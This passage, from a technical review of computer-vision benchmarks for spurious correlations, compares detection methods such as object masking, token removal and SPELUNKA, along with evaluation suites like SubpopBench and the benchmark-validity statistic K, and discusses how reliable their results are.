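| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

Toothbrushes and people are almost uncorrelated in the training data, as are birds and sheep, so a search for strong correlations would have missed both pairs. One possible explanation for the toothbrushes is that the tag "person" is too broad. People in toothbrush photographs may often be in close-up with a hand at the mouth, and a network could use that view as a cue even if people are no more common in those photographs than in others.

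For birds and sheep, chance is a more plausible explanation. Based on the shares in the table, only a few dozen photographs contain both. With 30 photographs, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points, and a search through 2,700 pairs will pick out some whose measured rate is high by chance.

The controlled benchmark also poorly predicted which methods would work on the whole of COCO. Feature splitting had the best average balanced accuracy of the five earlier methods on the object pairs. On the whole dataset, Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks images containing an object above those without it. Averaged over the 29 pairs with balanced groups, it was 46.2% for ordinary training, 44.7% for feature splitting and 47.3% for SPIRE. Feature splitting's result varied enough between runs that the method may have done no harm, but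 it showed no benefit. Plumb and colleagues suggest that the method's division of features into "in context" and "out of context" becomes less plausible when one network has many shortcuts to correct.

Some shortcuts in natural data are as strong as constructed ones. Plumb and colleagues used COCO's captions to train a network to tell runways from streets, without changing how often airplanes appeared with either. Average precision was 95.0% on the original mix of images and 48.9% on a balanced one. SPIRE raised precision on the balanced mix to 83.2%, a far larger gain than on the 29 object pairs. Airplanes are a sensible clue to a runway, though, and SPIRE's users must decide whether a cue is spurious.

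### What hiding an object changes

Plumb and colleagues checked whether the unnatural look of a grey box could change the model's answer by itself. Across all the pairs they tested, hiding the second object changed the answer 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%, so grey boxes alone don't usually have an effect as large as 40%.

This check isn't conclusive, because people often fill more of a picture than forks or frisbees do, and a larger box disturbs the image more. A box over a person can also hide the hand holding the racket. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the same photograph would be a better comparison. It is reassuring that the accuracy gaps on unedited photographs generally had the same sign as the correlation.

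The hiding test is also weaker for negative correlations. It needs photographs that contain both objects, and these are scarce when the objects rarely appear together, as with ties and cats.

Vision transformers let researchers remove part of an image without filling the gap. These networks divide an image into squares and turn each one into a list of numbers called a token. They can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can leave one out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test three networks on ImageNet. All three had the same design and divided each image into 196 squares, but they were trained differently.

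For each square k, Kang and colleagues computed its influence as

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the network's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without that square. They then divided the influence of squares outside the object's bounding box by the influence of those inside, using either the average or the maximum of each set. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. They left out 11,221 images in which the box covered nearly everything. The mean ratios for the rest were:

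| Ratio | Images | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All three networks correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average | All three networks correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO and MAE first train a network on images without labels. On the images that all three networks classified correctly, the DINO network relied least on the surroundings, even though the networks share a design.

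Kang and colleagues conclude that correctly classified images generally have lower ratios, but their averages show this only for DINO. The maximum ratios differ mainly for small objects. For objects covering 121 to 160 squares, the network trained with labels had a maximum ratio of 0.51 on correctly classified images and 0.39 on misclassified ones, the reverse of the overall pattern.

The classes with the highest ratios also show how hard it is to define a spurious cue with a box. Among the images that the network trained with labels classified correctly, "space bar" had the highest maximum ratio of any class, at 4.99. The box surrounds only the space bar, so the other keys count as background, although they are a reasonable way to recognize a space bar. Ping-pong balls and ice hockey pucks also scored high, partly because they can be as small as a single square. Other examples are clearer.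 The most influential squares sometimes covered a watermark, and in several sports classes the networks focused on people instead of the labelled object.

Removing one square at a time can also miss a shortcut that is spread over the image. If water fills 100 squares behind a bird, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, so a network that relied entirely on the water could have a low ratio. The method is better suited to compact cues such as watermarks than to backgrounds like those in Waterbirds.

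### Objects without their usual companions

Comparing unedited photographs avoids the problems of removing objects. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, who developed feature splitting, used a trained network to choose the pairs. For an object b and a possible companion z, they computed

bias(b, z) = average predicted probability of b in images with b and z / average predicted probability of b in images with b but not z

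If a network gives "skis" an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.2 when no person is, the bias is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Singh and colleagues measured this bias on a held-out fifth of the training images. They required the companion object to appear in at least 10% to 20% of the object's images, depending on the dataset, and kept the 20 pairs with the highest bias. The bias works in one direction, so a network that relies on people to detect skis may not rely on skis to detect people.

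They then made two test sets for each pair. In the "co-occur" set, every image of the object also shows its companion, and in the "exclusive" set, none does. Both sets also include images without the object. Ordinary training gave these results:

| Dataset | Measure | With companion | Without companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff (objects and materials) | Mean average precision | 66.2% | 24.5% |
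| DeepFashion (clothing attributes) | Top-3 recall | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Animals with Attributes | Mean average precision | 72.2% | 19.4% |

These gaps are much larger than most of those in constructed benchmarks, but they come from the 20 most biased pairs in each dataset, so they aren't typical. In COCO-Stuff's training data, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. Average precision also falls when the object is rare in the test set, even if the network recognizes it equally well.

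Suppose a network finds 80% of skis in both tests and wrongly reports skis in 400 (1%) of 40,000 other images. In a test with 1,000 ski images, 800 of its 1,200 reports are correct (67%), compared with only 12 of 412 (3%) in a test with 15 ski images. Part of the gaps for COCO-Stuff and Animals with Attributes could therefore come from the measure. DeepFashion's recall doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated only on images that have the attribute.

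In one comparison, Singh and colleagues removed every training image in which an object appeared with its companion, so the network could no longer learn that the companion indicated the object. On COCO-Stuff, average precision rose only from 24.5% to 28.4% on the exclusive set, and fell from 66.2% to 28.7% on the co-occur set. The small gain on the exclusive set may understate the effect of the shortcut, because most of the images of the object were also lost. This makes the effect of the shortcut hard to separate from the effect of having too few examples.

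As with the selected COCO pairs, the photographs also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards usually appear from similar viewpoints when people are present and from more varied ones when alone.

Feature splitting has had mixed results on unusual photographs. UnRel is a collection of photographs showing objects in odd situations, such as a dog riding a bike. Singh and colleagues found that feature splitting raised average precision on UnRel from 42.0% to 52.1%, but only three of their 20 biased categories appear in it. When Plumb and colleagues tried the method with other categories and a smaller network, average precision rose only from 38.9% to 39.6%. The benefit seems to depend heavily on which objects and networks researchers choose.

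### Cues without the object

A network can miss an object that appears without its usual companion, and it can also report an object that isn't there because the companion is present. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors of 962 models into categories. It counted an error as a spurious correlation if the wrong answer was a class that often appears with something in the picture. In one of its examples, a model labeled a picture of a person in a ski mask in front of mountains as "ski", though no skis were in view.

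To find such classes, Peychev and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that people had labelled with everything visible. After excluding similar classes and pairs that appeared together only once, they were left with 1,019 pairs. For the most accurate models, these pairs accounted for up to 15% of the errors on human-made objects, the second-largest category. The share was much lower for animals and other organisms. If a model misclassifies 5% of the images of human-made objects, 15% of its errors is less than 1% of those images.

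The real number of such errors could be higher or lower. The program tries other explanations first, such as confusion between similar classes, and ignores errors caused by a missing companion. It can detect a cue only if the cue is itself an ImageNet class, so it can't detect a watermark. It also doesn't test whether the companion caused the error. Human experts had attributed 52 of one model's errors to spurious correlations. The program classified only seven of these the same way, put 22 in other categories, and left 23 unexplained. The 15% therefore roughly estimates how often errors involve classes that appear together, not how often shortcuts cause them.

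A more direct test is to show a network the cue without the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this with real photographs. They found the cues in a ResNet-50 that had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pixels, because pictures made from such a network's features tend to show recognizable objects. The search had five steps:

1. For each class, they multiplied the network's last-layer features by the class's weights and used principal component analysis to find how the results varied across its training images. This splits the score for class k into a constant and a sum of contributions, fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant, one for each component l.
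2. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase that component's contribution.
3. They kept the ten components whose images gave the network the most confidence in the class.
4. A researcher examined those images and five training photographs for each component, and marked components that mainly showed something other than the class. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.
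5. They collected photographs that contained a cue but no object of the class, and tested other ImageNet networks on them.

In one example, four networks classified photographs of bird feeders as "hummingbird" even though no hummingbird was present. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15%. This is far below the 95% correlation level in Waterbirds, but the feeders appear in no other class, so a feeder identifies the class perfectly in training. With classes of equal size, a cue that appears in 15% of one class and in no others has a phi coefficient of about 0.39. A benchmark builder who looked only for cues present in most of a class's images would miss the feeders.

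This type of error can't occur in the ordinary Waterbirds test, because every picture contains a bird of one of the two classes. The nearest equivalent in a controlled benchmark is the Just Spurious group in the COCO pairs. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) adapts several benchmarks to the related problem of whether a detector can recognize that an image contains none of the known classes, even when it has a familiar background. The tests include Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spurious ImageNet, the set of photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected.

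A network without a "none of these" option has to choose a class for an empty feeder, and "hummingbird" may be a reasonable guess, though high confidence in it is harder to justify. The networks also classified some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" was an available answer. These are clearer errors because the feeder influenced the answer more than the visible bees did.

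The 322 features are not a complete count, because the search covered only ten components per class in one network. Neuhaus and colleagues report that most of the features also affect a wide range of other ImageNet networks. Using real photographs avoids the need to cover objects with grey boxes and shows that the cue alone can trigger the answer, but not how often the network needs the cue when the object is present. For example, a network might label an empty feeder as a hummingbird and still recognize every hummingbird in a tree.

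### Models trained on images and text

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, often without a fixed list of classes. Researchers may not know which objects appeared together in training, so they have to infer a spurious correlation from the model's behaviour. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a set of 1,364 questions about images in which a common association suggests the wrong answer. The questions cover 124 types of correlation. In the published version, the best of the 15 models tested answered 35.0% correctly.

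The benchmark contains only patterns that its developers had identified and validated as misleading, so this low score doesn't mean that shortcuts cause 65% of the mistakes these models make in general use. Like the eight accepted COCO pairs, the patterns are useful for testing a remedy but can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The score is also for models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

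Fine-tuning on generated examples improved performance on types of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the models learned something that applies beyond particular pairs of objects. But their overall performance fell. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts. Another possibility is that fine-tuning made them rely less on useful context or damaged skills unrelated to shortcuts.

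SpuriVerse still needs questions with known answers. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a method that searches for associations without them. It works on image retrieval, where a model ranks images by how well they match some text:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, such as photographs of faces.
2. A language model extracts the objects, settings and other details from the captions, and a program merges words with the same meaning.
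3. The model under test ranks the images for a query, such as "person".
4. The program compares how often each detail appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

One of the models tested, AIMV2, ranked faces for the query "person". The share of images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher among its top results than in the whole collection, and the share captioned "smiling" was 12.3 points higher. Every image showed a person, so neither detail should have affected the ranking. Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare across five models, 14 had the same direction in both collections, which makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one collection. The exception was "smiling" in a version of CLIP, which was 8.7 points below the collection's share in the first test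 and 2.0 points above it in the second.

The captioning model can make mistakes too. Parent and colleagues show that errors need not reverse an association. If the captioner mentions a detail in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

The direction is correct whenever α is larger than β, provided the captioner is equally accurate on the top-ranked images and on the rest. Suppose 30% of the faces are smiling in both the whole collection and the top results, and the captioner never reports a smile that isn't there. If it mentions 60% of the smiles in the whole collection but 80% of those in the top results, the observed shares are 18% and 24%. The method would report a difference of 6 points, above its usual threshold of 5, although the true difference is zero. This could happen if the captioner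 and the ranking model both respond most strongly to obvious smiles.

Even a real difference shows only that smiling is associated with the ranking, not that it affects the ranking, because smiling faces might also be better lit or closer to the camera. A pair of photographs edited to differ only in the smile would test the cause more directly. SPELUNKA is therefore most useful for finding unexpected cues that researchers can test in a controlled experiment.

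## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

If these benchmarks all measure the same ability, a mitigation method that does well on one should do well on the others. The COCO results give some reason to doubt this, since feature splitting helped on the controlled object pairs but not on the whole dataset. A fair comparison requires testing many methods on many benchmarks under the same rules.

### SubpopBench

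Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench, a shared code library, to make such comparisons possible. For every method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained the model three times with the combination that did best on validation data. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

They distinguish four ways in which training and test data can differ, and a dataset can have more than one:

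| Type of shift | What changes | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute predicts the label only in training | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare in training | Waterbirds, NICO++, CheXpert |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are rare in training | Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++, CheXpert |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values are missing from training | NICO++, ImageNetBG |

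CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as attributes. ImageNetBG has nine broad classes from ImageNet and no attribute labels. NICO++ here has 60 classes and six contexts, and is not the resampled version with superclasses.

The types of shift respond to different remedies. Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlation was the main problem and by 11.9 points where class imbalance was. It made no difference for attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for attribute generalization. Benchmarks that test different types of shift are therefore likely to rank methods differently.

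Rankings within a single benchmark can also depend on the metric. On MIMIC-CXR, another set of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4% but reduced the minimum precision across classes from 71.1% to 68.7%. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off between the two metrics on several datasets.

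### Best on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

Bell and colleagues used the published SubpopBench results to calculate how strongly the methods' worst-group accuracies correlated between benchmarks. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Results from WILDS, another collection of benchmarks, showed similar disagreement.

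The NICO++ result depends partly on which labels the methods received. In the results Bell and colleagues used, methods could see the attribute labels, and DFR balanced all the groups. NICO++ has 360 groups, at least one of which has no training images. Balancing so many small groups probably left DFR with too few images. Its average accuracy was also low, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ordinary training, so the problem wasn't limited to one group.

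Yang and colleagues also ran the methods without attribute labels, so DFR could balance only the 60 classes. In that setting, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy in their main table on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues point out that scores varied across methods on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the disagreement doesn't come from methods having nearly identical scores on one of them. On NICO++, however, DFR and one other method that retrains the last layer account for two thirds of the variance. Without them, the standard deviation is only 3.1 points.

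The worst groups in NICO++ also seem to be tiny. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% on their worst group in all three runs, which would be unlikely with several hundred images but not with five or ten. With ten images, the standard error at 40% accuracy is about 15 points, so most of the ranking on NICO++ could be noise.

### Three requirements for a useful benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that compares mitigation methods:

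1. **Ordinary training must fail on some group.** Otherwise there is nothing to mitigate. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's accuracy across groups.
2. **The benchmark must tell methods apart.** They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly, and agreement should fall as the problems become less alike.

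The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Mutual information between label and attribute, an obvious candidate, depends only on the group counts and doesn't reflect how easily a model can learn either one.

Bell and colleagues built two datasets for the study with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so the mutual information is about 0.54 bits in all three. Citybirds places the birds from Waterbirds in urban or rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. But a linear classifier using a pretrained network's features identified the continent no better than chance, although it could tell animals from plants well. A network can hardly use the continent as a shortcut if it can't recognize it.

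### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues instead compare two models with the same design. One has ordinary training, and the other has a reweighted loss that makes relying on the attribute costly. Each image *i* in the reweighted loss gets the weight

wᵢ = N / N(aᵢ, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training images and N(aᵢ, yᵢ) is the number in that image's group. All groups then have the same total weight. In the example of dogs and sofas, an image from a group of 50 counts 19 times as much as one from a group of 950.

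The next step is to measure how well each model predicts the labels in the worst test group. A model's likelihood for that group is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct labels. K is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

K = log [P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ordinary model)]

X is the set of images in the worst group and Y is their labels. The logarithm turns the products into sums, so each image contributes the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The published values are presumably per-image averages, because a sum over hundreds of images would be much larger.

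Suppose the worst group has three dogs without sofas:

| Image | Ordinary model, P(dog) | Reweighted model, P(dog) | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Second dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Third dog | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 |

The average K is 0.90, so the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 2.5 times as much probability as the model without reweighting does. K is close to zero if reweighting makes no difference and negative if it makes the model worse on this group.

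K, which Bell and colleagues call a Bayes factor, is closer to an ordinary likelihood ratio on test data. A Bayes factor normally averages the likelihood over all the parameter values a model could have, whereas K uses one trained version of each model.

K depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If the ordinary model gives the correct class for a dog image a probability of 0.001 and the reweighted model gives it 0.01, both models are wrong, but the image still adds 2.3 to the sum.

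### Changing the correlation and adding noise

To check that K behaves as intended, Bell and colleagues altered existing benchmarks in several ways:

| Change | Effect on K |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation, in Waterbirds and in CelebA | Rises |
| More noise in the Waterbirds backgrounds | Falls |
| Plain grey backgrounds | Falls about as far as with pure noise |
| More noise in the backgrounds, with no correlation | Little or no change |
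| More noise over the birds | Rises |
| More attribute labels flipped at random | K becomes less able to detect the correlation |

Noise in the pictures does not change mutual information, so these tests support using a statistic that depends on the model. The birds' outlines remained visible even under the most noise, so the task was always possible without the background.

K was also fairly stable. When Bell and colleagues replaced the reweighted model with one trained by group DRO, the new values correlated at 0.97 with the old ones. Other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9, but they changed these settings for both models together, so the results don't show what happens when only one model is well tuned.

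### How the benchmarks scored

To test the third requirement, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K, and fitted a straight line for each benchmark. The slope in the last column is how much the correlation falls for each additional unit of difference, so a larger slope is better. The middle columns give standard deviations in percentage points.

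| Benchmark | K | Accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy across methods | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits (CMNIST) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
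| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – |

If K is an average of natural logs, the reweighted model gives the correct label about 11 times as much probability as the ordinary model on CelebA and 3.7 times as much on Waterbirds. The ratio is 1.2 on MetaShift and about 0.6 on NICO++, so reweighting makes the model worse on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI, a text benchmark with a K of −0.15, meet only the first two. Bell and colleagues add that MultiNLI's creators designed it for another purpose. They also say that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

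The tests have no stated numerical thresholds for passing. ImageNetBG fails the test for telling methods apart with a standard deviation of 2.16 points, while MetaShift passes with 2.95. ImageNetBG's reported standard deviation across groups, 0.65 points, also looks too small. In the SubpopBench results, ordinary training averaged 88.4% over ImageNetBG's nine classes and 81.0% on the worst one, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. Even 2.6 would be the lowest value in the column, so the conclusion would probably be the same.

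### What else can raise or lower K

Reweighting the groups corrects an imbalance between classes as well as the link between label and attribute, so a high K could reflect either. SubpopBench provides a way to check. When methods had no attribute labels, resampling could balance only the classes and left the link with the attribute in place. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Benchmark | K | Ordinary training | Classes balanced | Change |
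|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 41.7% | 74.3% | +32.6 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 57.6% | 74.1% | +16.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 69.1% | 70.0% | +0.9 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 82.1% | 81.0% | −1.1 |

CheXpert and Waterbirds have almost the same K, but balancing the classes helps enormously on CheXpert and hardly at all on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues also don't list spurious correlation among CheXpert's problems, so its high K probably comes mostly from class imbalance. A version of K that compared the group-reweighted model with a class-reweighted one would better separate the effects of spurious correlation and class imbalance.

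A low K can have several causes too. In Animals vs. Plants, the network can't easily recognize the attribute. In MetaShift, the correlation may be too weak to do much harm, since even the smallest group has 196 of the 2,276 training images. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels, so reweighting can use only the classes. In NICO++, many groups are too small for reweighting to work well. Reweighting helps on all the benchmarks with a high K, but those with a low K may have little in common, so there is no strong reason to expect them to agree. A flat line for one of them is weak evidence that it is invalid.

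Part of the agreement between benchmarks with similar K also follows from how K is defined. K measures how much reweighting improves on ordinary training in the worst group, and the rankings compare ordinary training, reweighting and related methods on that same group. If reweighting helps a lot on two benchmarks, it will tend to rank above ordinary training on both. K is therefore reasonable for predicting which methods will help, but weaker as independent evidence that a benchmark measures reliance on a shortcut.

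Each line is also based on few points, because the study covers only 11 benchmarks. Two of them, Waterbirds and Citybirds, differ only in their backgrounds, and they have the two steepest slopes. Comparing them with each other gives each line a point with no difference in K and probably high agreement, so some of their apparent validity could come from having a near copy in the study.

Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between image and text networks, but they report slopes for CivilComments and MultiNLI, the only two text benchmarks in the study. A line needs at least two points, and each of these benchmarks can be compared with only one other text benchmark, so the slopes must include comparisons with image benchmarks. This test therefore gives little support to the verdict that MultiNLI is invalid.

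### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset could compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, with region as the attribute.

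The usual alternative is to choose the method with the best average. Over all the benchmarks, this was group DRO. Over the valid ones, it was resampling, which draws equally from every group. The three strategies gave these worst-group accuracies:

| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Closest benchmark | Benchmark used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% | CheXpert |
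| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% | Waterbirds |
| CMNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% | CMNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% | NICO++ |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of the five, NICO++, this strategy chose resampling, so it tied with using resampling every time. It won on the other four by 0.1 to 1.1 points but lost on MetaShift by 7.7 points. Averaged over the eight datasets, using resampling every time did slightly better.

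The MetaShift loss shows that even the closest benchmark can be far away. MetaShift's K is 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmarks were CMNIST at 0.80 and NICO++ at −0.47. These two are almost equally far from MetaShift, so a small change in K would have changed the choice of method.

Computing K also requires attribute labels for the new dataset, and anyone who has those labels could test a few good methods directly on validation data. Bell and colleagues identify four methods that did consistently well across their benchmarks: group DRO, reweighting, resampling and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. Trying these four would take more computing than training the two models for K, but would measure performance on the dataset itself.

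### The same benchmark in two studies

Before asking whether two benchmarks agree, it is worth asking whether one benchmark gives the same answer twice. Bell and colleagues retrained the methods using the SubpopBench procedure, so their results can be compared with those of Yang and colleagues. The earlier Waterbirds and CelebA figures here are as reprinted by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. All are worst-group accuracies:

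| Benchmark | Group DRO, Yang | Group DRO, Bell | Resampling, Yang | Resampling, Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 84.8% | 77.7% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MetaShift | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| NICO++ | 37.8% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 35.6% |

The studies' results differ by about 2 to 10 points, more than most of the differences between strategies in the practical test. The best method on Waterbirds also changed from DFR to LISA, which trains on blends of images from different groups.

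The most striking change is on NICO++, where focal loss, which concentrates training on images the network classifies poorly, rose from a tie for 15th of 19 in the earlier results, below ordinary training, to first in the new ones. Its 37.78% is exactly the average of 40%, 40% and 33.33%, and the 35.56% for resampling is the average of 40%, 33.33% and 33.33%. If the worst groups are as small as these fractions suggest, one photograph in one run could account for the difference between the two methods. Some of the disagreement between NICO++ and other benchmarks is therefore likely to be noise in NICO++.

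### Later results across several benchmarks

Newer methods show disagreement of the same kind. Park and colleagues compare their own method, SCER, with several others. ElRep penalizes large values in a network's final features, and PDE starts training on a small part of the data and gradually adds more. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
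|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.5% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

PDE and ElRep beat group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but fall below ordinary training on MetaShift. More careful tuning on the first two datasets may be part of the reason, because those scores come from earlier papers, while Park and colleagues ran both methods on the other two datasets. SCER's lead has a similar weakness, because it comes from the paper that introduces the method.

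In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks disagreed on a different task. They used ten benchmarks to study coresets, which are small parts of a training set chosen to replace the whole. Many selection methods score each image by how difficult or unusual it is, and the researchers tested whether these scores could identify minority images.

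One score counts how often a network learns an image and then forgets it during training. Its average precision for finding minority images was 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order, and 35.9% on MetaShift, compared with 30.4%. Scores based on an image's position among a pretrained network's features picked out minority images on coloured digits and, to a lesser extent, on Waterbirds, but did little better than chance on MetaShift, CivilComments and a version of UrbanCars where the second object was the cue. Testing only on coloured digits and Waterbirds would have made these scores seem much more useful than they are on the other datasets.

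### Test sets that reward the shortcut

Bell and colleagues' first requirement is that ordinary training must fail, because two earlier studies found that it can be surprisingly robust when well tuned. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) comes from the related field of domain generalization, which studies whether models work on kinds of data absent from training. It compared methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them. Joshi and colleagues (2023) provided similar evidence for spurious correlations with SpuCo, the benchmark that includes the SpuCo Dogs dataset.

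Ordinary training might do well because the other methods are ineffective, or because the test doesn't penalize shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a test set misspecified if its data differ from the training data without making the spurious correlation harmful. According to an earlier account of the theory, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a reliable test must reverse the correlation or sufficiently weaken it.

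The invented cat and dog classifiers show what "sufficiently" means. The one that uses both clues is right 99% of the time where they agree and 60% where they conflict, so if they agree in a share q of the test images, its accuracy is 0.99q + 0.60(1 − q):

| Share of test images where the clues agree | Animal only | Both clues |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 97.1% |
| 92% | 95% | 95.9% |
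| 90% | 95% | 95.1% |
| 80% | 95% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 79.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 62.0% |

The ranking of the classifiers changes when the test set's correlation level falls just below 90%. A test set at 92% differs from the training set, and the sofa is less helpful there, but the classifier that uses it still scores higher. It scores lower only when the change is larger. Balanced test sets such as the one in Waterbirds are designed to make that larger change, while a dataset of photographs collected from a new source may not.

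*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that models trained on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label, did well on test data with a similar link between colour and label and badly on data where the link was reversed. Adding more data with the usual link to the benchmark left a large gap between the worst and typical results. Adding data with the reversed link made the gap much smaller, because more than one part of the benchmark then contradicted the usual rule. The size of the failure therefore depends on which training and test sets the benchmark includes, as well as on the method.

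Salaudeen and colleagues find misspecified tests by looking for "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. Under their conditions for a good test, the pattern disappears, because relying on the spurious correlation raises accuracy on data like the training set and lowers it on the shifted data. They found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they checked. These datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

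Accuracy on the line isn't conclusive by itself, because it also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a weaker classifier gets 94% right where the animal and sofa agree and 55% where they conflict. Its 39-point drop is the same as that of the stronger classifier that uses both clues, but the stronger one is more accurate on the training mix (97.1% against 92.1%) and on a balanced test (79.5% against 74.5%). Comparing these two models would show accuracy on the line, although using the sofa lowers the accuracy of both on the balanced test. A better check would include models that differ mainly in how much they use the cue.

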